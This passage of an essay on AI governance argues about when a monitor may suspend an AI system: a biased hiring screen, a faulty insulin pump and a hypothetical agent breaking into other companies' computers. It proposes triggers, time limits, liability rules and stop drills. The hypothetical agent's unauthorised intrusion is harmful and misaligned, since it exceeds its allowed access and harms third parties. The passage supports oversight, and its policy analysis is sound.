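The case for letting the monitor act alone depends on how much harm a delay would do. If the authority took the full seven days to deal with version 5, the screen would wrongly reject about 50 more people than its limit allows. That harm is real, but employers could reconsider many of them. Suspending the screen for the same week would leave recruiters with about 3,500 applications to read, which would take nearly 600 hours at ten minutes each. Returning to version 4 would protect the applicants with almost no drawbacks.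 The monitor could recommend this to the provider and each employer without needing the power to force them. Employers that suspected discrimination would already have to stop using version 5 under Article 26(5).

Seven days is far too long to wait when an insulin pump is miscalculating doses or an agent is breaking into another company's computers, and even an hour may be too long. A monitor should be able to stop the dangerous activity at once, without necessarily switching everything off. The pump could return to a fixed dose set by a doctor, since a patient may also die without insulin. The agent could lose access to outside networks while its records stayed intact for investigators.

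The main objection to letting a private monitor suspend an AI system is that a company would be exercising a public power. It might stop a system by mistake or to please another client, and the provider's customers could lose a service they relied on. A public monitor would be easier to hold to account, but it could also make mistakes. The authority can reduce the danger by defining in advance what triggers a suspension, such as any unauthorised access to an outside computer, so that the monitor applies a rule instead of deciding what is acceptable. The monitor would have to notify the authority immediately, and the suspension would end after, say, 72 hours unless an official confirmed it. The authority would need somebody on duty at weekends, because otherwise the suspension could lapse before anyone read the notice, and a dangerous agent could regain its access.

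The rules on compensation also matter, because having to pay for every mistaken suspension would make the monitor hesitate when it should act, but never having to pay might make it careless. The monitor could be liable only when it ignored the trigger or acted in bad faith, with a public fund covering the provider's losses from honest mistakes.

People may also fail to use a power they clearly have. Perez describes a man who fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A monitor should therefore name the person on each shift who decides whether to suspend the system, and practise suspending a copy of it at least once a year, partly to check that the stop still works after the latest update.
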